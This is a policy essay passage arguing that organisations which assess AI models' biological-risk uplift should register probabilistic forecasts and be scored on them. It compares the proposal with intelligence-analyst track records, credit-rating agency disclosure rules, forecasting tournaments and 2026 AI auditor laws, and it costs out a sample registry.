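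The word "could" also protects an author from being proved wrong, as Tetlock notes in a passage reported by Priceonomics. It does so whether the author is careful or evasive. SecureBio and RAND used the word about uplift in future trials, and they may simply have been unsure, as scientists often are.

Audiences don't always punish vagueness or overconfidence. Tetlock asks whether a television producer would rather book a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia or one who weighs the forces on both sides and expects little to change. Verifiers probably face less pressure to sound confident, because their main readers are developers and governments, but few of those readers seem to be asking for scores.

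A scorecard might also embarrass the verifier. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares what the leaders of medical trials predicted about their own trials with what happened.

| What the investigators predicted | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial will succeed on its primary outcome | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
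| It will recruit as many patients as planned | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| It will close on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

These people presumably knew their trials better than almost anyone, yet on the primary outcome they scored no better than someone who always said 50%, and on the other two they did much worse. They had some skill at telling the likelier successes from the likelier failures, but their optimism outweighed it. Verifiers don't run the projects they judge, so they may have less reason for optimism. Still, the study shows that people with inside knowledge can score poorly, so verifiers have a reason to fear being scored, even though everyone else has a reason to want their scores.

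In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock expected few experts to volunteer to be tested. He wrote that an expert who had made a comfortable living without accountability would have to be "exceptionally honest or masochistic" to risk that living by taking a test. The passage appears in a 2019 blog post, *book review expert political judgment*.

### Who grants access and who pays

A verifier also has to consider how its track record will look to the companies that give it access to their models. In its review of 2025, AISI reports that it has tested more than 30 leading models and that "Developers continue to work with us" because its evaluations are rigorous. Rigor may well be the reason, but developers can also stop if the arrangement is voluntary. Suppose a verifier has usually expected more uplift than trials found. A developer choosing its next verifier might avoid that one as alarmist,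 but might not mind one that usually expects too little.

Money creates a similar pressure. SecureBio sells tests to some of the companies whose models it assesses. The industry also helped fund the only laboratory trial that has settled forecasts. Hong and colleagues report that two funders, the Frontier Model Forum (a body set up by leading AI developers) and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The arrangement is ordinary and openly declared, and it doesn't show that any developer has discouraged a verifier from keeping score. A good record could also win a verifier more work. The pressure from access and payment is plausible, but the evidence is only circumstantial.

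There is even less evidence that fear of lawsuits keeps verifiers from giving numbers. A verifier might worry that a lawyer would quote its 2% estimate in court after an attack, but vague wording may give less legal protection than the verifier hopes. Italian prosecutors charged the L'Aquila scientists with manslaughter over a superficial risk assessment and statements that had falsely reassured residents before the earthquake. A verifier that wrote "the risk is low" could face a similar accusation.

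### A job that belongs to nobody

Even a verifier that isn't worried about how it would score has to find time to check its past claims. By the time a trial's results are published, developers have usually replaced the model it tested, and the verifier's staff are busy testing the next one. A developer about to release a model wants results for that model, not a review of how well the verifier judged the previous one.

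Intelligence agencies are far larger than any verifier, but according to Mandel and Irwin, most of them don't proactively track the accuracy of their forecasts either, and so don't know what biases their analysts have. Mandel and Barnes give several reasons: analysts seldom use numbers, agencies don't routinely record what happened, researchers had only recently offered clear advice on how to measure accuracy, and some people may be nervous about the results.

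The Canadian forecasts were an exception largely because of one manager, Alan Barnes, who ran a division of analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. He made them attach a number to each term for uncertainty, and he was already checking how events had turned out when he met David Mandel, a government behavioural scientist who offered to do the statistics. In Policy Options, Mandel calls the meeting "fortuitous" and says that intelligence organisations hardly ever track forecasts this way, which he finds unsurprising because it takes so much time.

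Professional habit is another reason. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, write that many people in the American intelligence community resist measuring accuracy and prefer to have experts critique each analysis. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, trace the profession's norms to prestigious insiders who relied on "common sense" instead of systematic testing. The outside reviews of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report take the same approach. METR examined whether the company's argument supported its conclusion, which is useful, but a well-argued judgement can still be wrong.

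The most important of these causes is probably that nobody is responsible for keeping track records, because that alone would prevent them. Even a verifier that was eager to be scored would have to pay someone to write the questions, chase the results and decide the unclear cases. Fear of blame helps explain why so few organisations assign this work to anyone.

### Does secrecy make scoring impossible?

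Outsiders now know how accurate the Canadian analysts were, even though the analysts worked with classified material. This suggests that a verifier can have its claims scored even if, as it might say, its evidence is too sensitive to share.

Mandel and Barnes began with 3,881 judgements from the division's reports. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and the rest were conditional forecasts or explanations of past and current events. The analysts had given numbers for 1,943 of the unconditional forecasts, and two experts from outside the division could clearly settle 1,562 of those. Mandel and Barnes dropped 48 more, mostly because they came from teams instead of individuals, and scored the remaining 1,514, about two thirds of the unconditional forecasts.

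The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who knew only how often the forecast events happened overall, and gave that figure every time, would have scored 0.240. The analysts also rarely hedged with forecasts between 40% and 60%.

The division learned from its scores that its analysts were underconfident, which it could correct for. The best correction on their scale changed 75% to 90%, for instance, and 25% to 10%. Adjusting all the forecasts this way cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts first. The analysts were also more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers. A verifier might likewise hedge most on the judgements its readers care about most, and without scores neither the verifier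 nor its readers would know.

The study's public data set lists each forecast's probability, outcome and Brier score, along with ratings of its difficulty and importance, so anyone can recalculate the scores without reading the intelligence reports. The analysts didn't have to change what they told policymakers, because the probabilities stayed inside the division. Verifiers could likewise begin by writing a probability beside each judgement in an internal draft.

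Secrecy alone is therefore a poor reason not to keep track records. A better reason is that verifiers have far fewer outcomes to score against than the Canadian analysts had. The analysts' division produced more than 200 scorable forecasts a year, and the outside experts could establish what had happened in most cases. But nobody may ever measure whether a model would have helped a novice with the step that worried a verifier. The Canadian study offers no solution to this shortage of outcomes.

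### The case against keeping score

Tetlock and Mellers welcomed the Canadian study but doubted that its scores meant as much as they seemed to. Most of the forecasts were short-term, with 59% covering less than six months and 96% less than a year. More than half had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which require being almost certain and right. A weather forecaster in Phoenix, where the weather seldom changes, can get a good score more easily than one in St. Louis. The Canadian experts rated more than half of the questions as "harder", but they did so after the outcomes were known, and knowing the answer can make a question look easier or harder than it was.

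A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extracted 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be coded, and again found good accuracy. It found no support for the idea that the skill came mainly from easy topics. For example, the reports' key judgements were no less accurate than their other forecasts. This partly answers the concern about easy topics, but the same researchers produced both results.

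Verifiers who keep records will have a reason to prefer easy, short-term questions. Having somebody else write the questions removes most of the temptation, but it doesn't shorten the wait for distant outcomes or show how hard a question was. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a forecaster who gives a high probability to a deadly clash between China and Japan by a certain date. No clash occurs, and the forecaster gets a bad score. But the two navies may have come very close, or the clash may come a month later. Bad forecasters often make the excuse that the event almost happened, although this is sometimes true.

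#### Pressure towards the consensus

Scoring might also make verifiers afraid to disagree with everyone else. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) works out when this would happen. In its model, forecasters share a starting belief, each sees some private evidence, and they all publish at once. Once the outcome is known, the market compares it with each forecast to judge who had good information.

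Suppose everyone expects 7% of the AI group to finish in the next trial, and a verifier has private evidence that, taken alone, points to 27%. If the shared expectation and the private evidence are equally reliable, the verifier's honest forecast is 17%, halfway between them. Readers who assume the forecast is honest can work backwards from 17% to 27%, and will judge the quality of the verifier's evidence by how close 27% comes to the result. But the verifier expects a result of about 17%, so it wants readers to think its evidence pointed to 17%. To give that impression, it must announce 12%, halfway between 7% and 17%.

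Readers who understand this will stop taking the forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the forecasts then no longer lean towards the consensus on average, but they carry less information than honest ones would. A verifier that writes "limited help" where it could have written 17% similarly gives readers less information, whatever its motive.

A contest has the opposite effect. If only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, each one gains by differing from the others, so the verifier would announce more than 17%. The empirical studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite fit the contest theory better, because high forecasts tended to be too high. Real forecasters may respond to both pressures and also have ordinary biases. Marinovic and the same two economists later combined all three in one model in a handbook chapter (2013).

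In the 2006 model, a forecaster whose reward depends only on the forecast's accuracy reports honestly. A registry that publishes proper scores without naming a winner comes close to meeting that condition. Sealing the forecasts prevents copying, but forecasters still have a reason to move their forecasts towards a starting belief that everybody knows. Some of this problem would remain because a registry can't stop readers from judging for themselves who is well informed.

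#### Little reward for studying rare disasters

Estimating the chance of a rare event more accurately takes a great deal of work and improves a verifier's score very little. If the true chance of some disaster is 5% and a careless verifier says 1%, its expected Brier score is only 0.0016 worse than if it had said 5%. If it says 50% about a trial result whose true chance is 30%, its expected score is 0.04 worse, which is 25 times as large a difference. A verifier that wanted to improve its score would therefore assign its best people to the trial and give the disaster less attention.

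The logarithmic score reduces this problem. On the same two mistakes, the expected losses are about 0.04 for the disaster and 0.08 for the trial, so the trial mistake loses only twice as much. But these are long-run averages, and in most years the careless verifier will still score slightly better than one that said 5%. A verifier also loses points when its warning leads a developer to prevent the harm. Scores can't be the main reason to investigate unlikely catastrophes, so whoever pays verifiers should fund that work separately.

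Tetlock and Mellers describe what happens when politicians berate an agency for its latest mistake. After missing an attack, analysts warn more readily, and after a false alarm, they warn less. They trade one kind of error for the other without getting better at telling real dangers from imaginary ones. Only a record that includes both kinds of error could show whether a verifier is improving.

#### Evidence without a forecast

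Some verifiers may reply that they report measurements and never claimed to forecast. The AI Security Institute states that its trends report "should not be read as a forecast". The report found that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The proper way to check this finding is to run the study again, and it would make no sense to give the institute a Brier score for it.

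In the same report, however, AISI concludes that some of the barriers that confine risky research to trained specialists "are eroding". This judgement is about the world outside the tests, and governments may act on it. AISI can reasonably leave its measurements unscored, but this judgement should give it an expectation about the results of future trials, which it could state as a number.

If verifiers decline to give numbers, other people can try to infer them. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared intelligence reports with a prediction market by having readers estimate the probability that each report's wording implied. But a reader who already expects an event may read a high probability into an ambiguous sentence, in which case the score partly reflects the reader's own expectations. A verifier can easily avoid this by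 publishing its own figures.

Tetlock raised a further objection in 2005 that better scoring rules can't resolve. He expected even a scrupulously fair rating system to soon have imitators, "faux rating systems" that promote whoever felt badly treated by the original. Whether scores deserve any trust therefore depends on who keeps them. A verifier with a poor score could help set up a second registry with more favorable questions, and a busy official might not know which to believe.

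## Institutions that could keep the records

Credit-rating agencies in the United States have had to publish figures on their own accuracy since 2007. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, with AAA as the top grade. It is much like a verifier, because it often sees company information that investors don't and publishes a short verdict, usually for a fee from the borrower. Bai (2010), in *The Performance Disclosures of Credit Rating Agencies*, writes that borrowers who dislike a preliminary rating can leave without paying. She also writes that the agencies gave their top grade to 75% of $3.2 trillion in subprime mortgages, which lost substantial value within months.

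### What the rating agencies disclose

A credit rating agency registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must publish default and transition rates for each grade over periods of one, three and ten years. The default rate is the share of borrowers with that grade that failed to repay, and the transition rates are the shares that moved to each of the other grades.

A credit rating agency issues grades instead of probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score. But if 2% of the borrowers it graded BB have defaulted within a year, a reader can treat its BB as roughly a 2% chance of default within a year. Someone could eventually do the same for a verifier that insists on phrases such as "limited help", but only if the verifier used the same phrase in dozens of attestations that later evidence could confirm or refute.

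The first version of the American rules worked badly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC hadn't specified how to calculate the figures. According to its report *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010), the rating agencies used different methods, so readers couldn't compare their figures. The SEC also made the rating agencies release samples of their past ratings, but the samples didn't represent all their ratings and lacked the information needed to calculate comparable figures. Bai gives the example of a regional government's bonds, which one agency might count as government debt and another as corporate debt. Anyone reconciling such differences faced 463,061 rows in Moody's 10% sample alone.

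In August 2014, the SEC changed its rules to specify how credit rating agencies calculate the figures, make them include defaults in their published histories, and stop them from removing withdrawn ratings. The SEC's *Rule 17g-1 and Form NRSO Supporting Statement (Final)* describes a sample table that every agency must now follow. A registry of verifiers' predictions would need such rules from the start, particularly the one about withdrawn ratings, because verifiers could similarly hide failed predictions by leaving them unopened.

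Even a standard table can mislead when the numbers are small. Egan-Jones, a smaller American rating agency, has a table in its *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification* that gives percentages for a group of one AAA rating, two AA+ ratings and four AA ratings. The only figure in the AAA row is 100%, and it describes one borrower. A verifier's first few years of results would look much the same, so a registry should print the number of predictions beside every average.

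The European Union leaves less of the work to the credit rating agencies. *Issuing of Credit Ratings* (2020), the part of the EU's regulation that covers disclosure, requires agencies to send their past ratings and performance data to a central store on a standard form. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises them, must publish the data and summarise the main developments every year. According to ESMA's guide to the system, the store calculates the statistics from the agencies' data by a fixed method. Investors can compare agencies by type of debt, region and period on one website, which ESMA (2018) said was updated twice a year.

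This system still depends on the agencies to send correct data. In July 2026, ESMA (2026) announced that it had fined Moody's German subsidiary €2,145,000 for negligent reporting. Of this fine, €202,500 was for performance data in the central store that had been incomplete or incorrect "over an extended period of time". Larger parts were for weak internal checks and unclear procedures, including the lack of any established process for correcting errors. The ratings on Moody's own website were unaffected, and the company may appeal. A registry of predictions can avoid much of this problem by collecting each prediction when the verifier makes it, so the verifier never has to report its own history.

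It is much harder to show that disclosure has made the agencies more accurate. For the first seven years the American figures were barely comparable. Bai also points out that data companies such as Bloomberg had sold much of the same information since the 1990s. That did not prevent the failures of 2007. She cites some evidence that agencies behave better when they fear for their reputations, but that fear works only if borrowers and investors use the figures to choose an agency. A borrower might instead choose a famous agency because nobody will question the choice, or prefer a generous agency to an accurate one.

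In May 2010, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board, rather than borrowers, assign ratings work to credit rating agencies based on their past performance. Congress dropped the idea because nobody had closely studied its effects. Applied to verifiers, this plan would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one, but it would also make verifiers compete on their scores, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. A board could avoid this by randomly assigning each model to one of the verifiers that meet a basic standard.

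### What an intelligence agency learned from a tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament in 2011. Five research teams, mostly based at universities, answered the same questions about world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. IARPA asked about 500 questions over four years. The teams recruited volunteers, combined their forecasts and sent IARPA a probability for every open question each day. IARPA controlled the questions and the scoring, and compared each team's Brier scores with those of a control group whose forecasts it simply averaged.

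The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers helped to lead, won. By Tetlock's account, it beat the control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. The project trained its volunteers, put them into teams, and gave more weight to forecasts from those with good records. It also grouped the best forecasters together and called them superforecasters.

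The design of IARPA's forecasting tournament suits verifiers because everyone faced the same questions and nobody marked their own answers. Hundreds of the questions had answers within months, so IARPA could tell which teams were better, but a registry of verifiers couldn't do so that quickly. The tournament showed that some people forecast world events better than others, but most of the volunteers used public information, so it did not test whether an organisation with secret files makes good use of them.

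The intelligence agencies adopted less of this than the results might suggest. They had an internal prediction market, where analysts with access to classified material could bet on events, but it closed in 2020. British officials opened their own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, that year. But Mandel and Irwin found in 2021 that most intelligence agencies don't track their accuracy. The tournament had more influence on researchers, and Tetlock went on to help found the Forecasting Research Institute.

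IARPA funds research projects that last a few years, which is long enough to learn how to score people but not to keep a record of rare events. A registry would need a permanent owner, or at least a plan for its records when its funding ends.

### Separating the jobs

Someone has to write the questions, make the predictions, decide the outcomes, calculate the scores and look after any secret entries.

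| Job | What it requires | Who should not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | Knowledge of biology and of upcoming studies | Verifiers, or the developers whose models the questions concern |
| Predicting | Access to evidence, some of it secret | Anyone who does one of the other jobs |
| Resolving | Access to the results and no stake in them | Verifiers, developers, or anyone who can see the unopened forecasts |
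| Scoring | A published formula | For public entries, anyone may do it |
| Holding secret entries | Security clearance and safe storage | Verifiers, developers, or the resolver |

The verifier must not do any of the other four jobs, because it could then pick easy questions and interpret unclear results in its own favour. One verifier shouldn't do these jobs for another either. SecureBio and RAND compete with AISI for influence and sometimes work with it, so even if they treated it fairly, a reader couldn't tell whether a harsh decision was honest.

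The same body can write questions and resolve them, as long as it has no stake in the answers. It knows what it meant by each question, which helps when a trial turns out slightly differently than expected. But it may be reluctant to admit that it wrote a question too badly to score. Verifiers should therefore be able to appeal to a second resolver who did not help write the question.

The resolver also must not see the forecasts. A resolver who knows that a respected institute gave 95% to an unclear event may lean towards "yes" without noticing. For public questions, the registry can easily hide the percentages until the outcome is settled. For secret predictions held in escrow, the verifier can seal the question and the percentage in separate files, so that the resolver reads only the question. Once the outcome is settled, whoever holds the other file opens it and calculates the score.

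Funding needs similar rules. The registry can accept developers' money if it goes into a common fund and the developers have no say over questions or publication. It shouldn't charge verifiers for each prediction, because that would give them a reason to make fewer.

### Four candidates

The table compares four existing or planned bodies as possible keepers of the records.

| Body | Independence | Access to secret evidence | Legal duty to keep such records | Likely lifespan |
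|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Publicly funded, but is itself a verifier | Yes, with developers' cooperation | None known | Fairly secure for now |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of a federal agency, but is itself a verifier | Yes, including in classified settings | None known | Depends on government priorities |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Not a verifier, but has worked with one | No regular access known | None | Depends on funding |
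| AI Biosecurity Lab | Non-profit, but developers would supply much of its support | Access to models promised, but not to withheld test results | None announced | Unknown |

AISI has the most money of the established bodies. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government announced another £120m for it in October 2026. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) calls AISI the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the newest models, and describes Britain as trying to be an "honest broker" on AI. AISI would struggle to be an honest broker in a dispute about its own accuracy. It would be more useful as the first large verifier to let someone else score it, which would also make it harder for smaller verifiers to justify refusing.

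CAISI has the same conflict, although its experience with classified work would help it advise on storing secret entries. Both institutes are also exposed to changes in government policy. Each began as an "AI Safety Institute" and was renamed in 2025, the British one in February and the American one in June. A minister who can redirect an institute can also end a project that has started to embarrass it.

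The Forecasting Research Institute is the best qualified to write questions and publish scores, since it has already done both for the 2025 trial and for its own tournament. But it would need help with secret entries, and it isn't fully independent of the verifiers. It worked with SecureBio on the o3 comparison, so someone else should resolve any question that depends on SecureBio's tests. The Institute has also published its own surveys of epidemic risk, and critics might suspect it of choosing questions that make those surveys look good. To address that suspicion, it could publish draft questions for comment before the verifiers see the final list.

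The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) does not give the lab the job of judging AI models or the people who test them, although the lab's name makes it sound like the obvious place to keep these records. The announcement describes an independent non-profit with £100m of public money, which will work with Britain's health and defence laboratories. The lab's first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

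The lab would also rely on companies whose models the verifiers assess. OpenAI has promised it £100m in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100m in credits, access to models and technical support. Together they would provide up to two thirds of the announced backing, and Stan points out that none of their share is cash. This is a sensible way to get good models to people working on vaccines. But a registry in the same building would sometimes have to publish that a verifier had been right to warn about OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, while other staff there depended on those companies for their tools. The announcement named no director, site or start date, so there is still time to decide what the lab shouldn't do.

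The lab's scientists could still suggest harmless stand-in tasks, and they would notice when a question about biology made no sense. One of the lab's government partners, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, might be a better place to store secret British entries, if it agreed and had no role in the attestations being scored.

None of the four bodies is sure to last as long as the record needs to. The registry should therefore let anyone copy its public list, including the hashes of sealed entries, and a few university libraries or national archives should keep copies. If the registry closed, another body could then continue the public record, but it could continue the secret part only if someone else also held the sealed files.

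### What the new auditor laws require

Two American states passed laws about AI auditors in 2026. If the laws required or allowed the states to record how often auditors are right, the legal mandate for keeping these records would already exist. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 "is going to be the year of the AI audit". She said California's new laws are a first step towards auditing requirements that may follow.

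#### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered" audit, which checks the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An assessment of how much a model helps novices may not count as a covered audit, so some verifiers might never have to register.

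The register will list each auditor's name, certifications and services, and the standards it applies, but it won't include a record of the auditor's past accuracy. The nearest requirement is that an auditor must describe the basis for "any claims" it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods, so the easiest way to comply is to make no such claims.

The agency will also collect misconduct reports and keep them for ten years after an auditor leaves the register. It can share them with other state agencies, but AB 1405 doesn't require it to publish them. An honest auditor that was wrong every time wouldn't break the independence rules and might never appear in a misconduct report.

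Two other provisions would help a registry of predictions. Auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, so a later examiner could find out what an auditor knew when it reached its verdict. Auditors also can't evaluate their own work, including assessments they largely designed for the developer. If California applied this rule to biological reviews, SecureBio might be unable to review results from tests it had helped Anthropic build.

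#### California's verification organisations

SB 813 is closer to the work of biological-risk verifiers. The chaptered text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the same agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Developers do not have to hire one. Applicants for designation must submit their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods.

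Each organisation must report to the California legislature every year on its standards and methods, relevant changes to its governance and funding, and changes to its application. It doesn't have to report whether its earlier judgements proved correct.

However, SB 813 lists what the agency must consider "at a minimum" when it sets criteria, so the agency can probably add others. The bill also lets the agency consider conduct that reasonably calls an organisation's competence into question when deciding whether to suspend it. The agency could ask applicants to answer a set of questions from finished but unpublished studies, and it could treat a refusal to register predictions as a gap in the application. It must convene working groups of engineers and safety experts before it settles its procedures, and someone could propose these measures there. It is less clear whether the agency could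 publish scores, since SB 813 doesn't mention them.

The agency should also avoid the problems the SEC had when it began registering rating agencies. GAO found that the SEC had registered 10 of 11 applicants, some despite unresolved concerns, partly because it had only 90 days to decide and no express authority to examine applicants first. State approval of a poor verifier could do more harm than no approval, even though California must print a notice that its published criteria do not endorse any AI system.

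#### Yearly audits in Illinois

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires every large developer of frontier models to hire an outside auditor each year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act's rules on safety frameworks. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings.

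The auditor's report must describe its methods, any serious departures from the rules, and the people who took part. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. These reports would let outsiders list each auditor's conclusions and who signed them. But an auditor could correctly find that a developer followed all its own procedures even though those procedures underestimated the danger. The audit provisions don't require anyone to compare auditors' findings with later events.

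The act may make such comparisons harder. The auditor can read all the unredacted documents it reasonably needs, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and stop the auditor from keeping any material. If the state holds the auditor's working papers, they are exempt from public-records requests. An auditor could therefore leave with little more than its conclusion and have no records to consult if a trial contradicts it two years later. As a precaution, the auditor could easily write down a probability on the last day of the visit, if the developer's security rules allowed it to take the note away.

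### Voluntary pledges

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators may see far more than those who receive a file or test a model for eighteen days. They might learn, for example, that filters had been off for eleven months.

Embedded evaluators would therefore make excellent forecasters but poor record-keepers, because they would depend on the company for access every day and might come to share its assumptions. Someone outside the company should hold their predictions from the first week. The companies could also promise not to end an evaluator's access because of a forecast, since an evaluator who fears losing access has good reason to write only "limited help".

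The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has more signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and unenforceable. As reported, neither the accord nor the two companies' pledges include a record of whether the evaluators or auditors are right. The companies could add one without waiting for a law by hiring only auditors that agree to register predictions with an outside body.

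### A small scheme

A registry could start without new legislation. The scheme below is invented for illustration, and its costs are rough guesses, except for the price of the laboratory trials.

Each year, five verifiers answer the same 20 questions. AISI, CAISI, SecureBio and RAND are the obvious first four, and the fifth place could go to a newcomer. Eight questions cover two laboratory uplift trials, four per trial, and the other twelve cover four computer-based studies of novices, three per study. Verifiers can add their own predictions, but these don't count towards the main score.

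The Forecasting Research Institute, or a similar body, could write the questions and run the public list. Three part-time resolvers from universities would judge the outcomes without seeing the forecasts. Each country would keep its own secret entries in a cleared government office that isn't a verifier, because an American verifier, for example, probably couldn't send classified predictions to London.

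The verifiers have three weeks to answer, and their forecasts remain sealed until the outcome is settled. The registry then follows a fixed publication rule:

- It publishes each forecast, outcome and score within 30 days of resolution, beside the public reference forecast and the other verifiers' average.
- It lists every unanswered question and scores it as if the verifier had given the reference forecast.
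- It keeps a verifier's page online after the verifier leaves.
- It prints the number of resolved predictions next to every average, and it names no winner.

If a government verifier can't reveal individual forecasts, the institution keeping the records could publish one rounded average for all 20 answers. Readers would learn less about that verifier than about the others, and the institution should explain this on the verifier's page.

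| Yearly cost | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Two staff to write questions and run the list | 300,000 |
| Three resolvers, 20 days each at $1,000 a day | 60,000 |
| Thirty outside forecasters at $2,000 each | 60,000 |
| Fixed payments of $50,000 to each of five verifiers | 250,000 |
| Software, secure storage and an outside check | 80,000 |
| **Registry alone** | **750,000** |
| Four computer-based studies at $150,000 each | 600,000 |
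| Two laboratory trials at $1.9 million each | 3,800,000 |
| **Registry and studies** | **5,150,000** |

The registry itself costs only about 0.5% of the additional £120m (roughly $160 million) for AISI. The fixed payments don't depend on how well a verifier scores, and they remove the excuse that verifiers have no time for this work. Nearly three quarters of the full cost is for the laboratory trials, which would be worth running even if nobody predicted their results.

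The 20 questions are equivalent to about 13.6 independent ones, given the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier for questions on the same study. The scheme would need a little over two years to collect the 29 independent questions needed to detect a verifier whose 80% predictions come true only 60% of the time. It would need about eight years to detect one whose 80% predictions come true 70% of the time. If nobody ran the laboratory trials, the first figure would rise to nearly three and a half years, and the record would not cover laboratory work. All these periods would be somewhat longer if several studies used the same models.

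The hardest part would be persuading five verifiers to join. Their customers have the most influence over them. CAISI and the EU's AI Office already pay SecureBio for work on biological risk, and either could make registered predictions a condition of its next contract. Developers could do the same when they invite a verifier to read a risk report. The registry could also publish which verifiers it had invited and when each accepted or declined.
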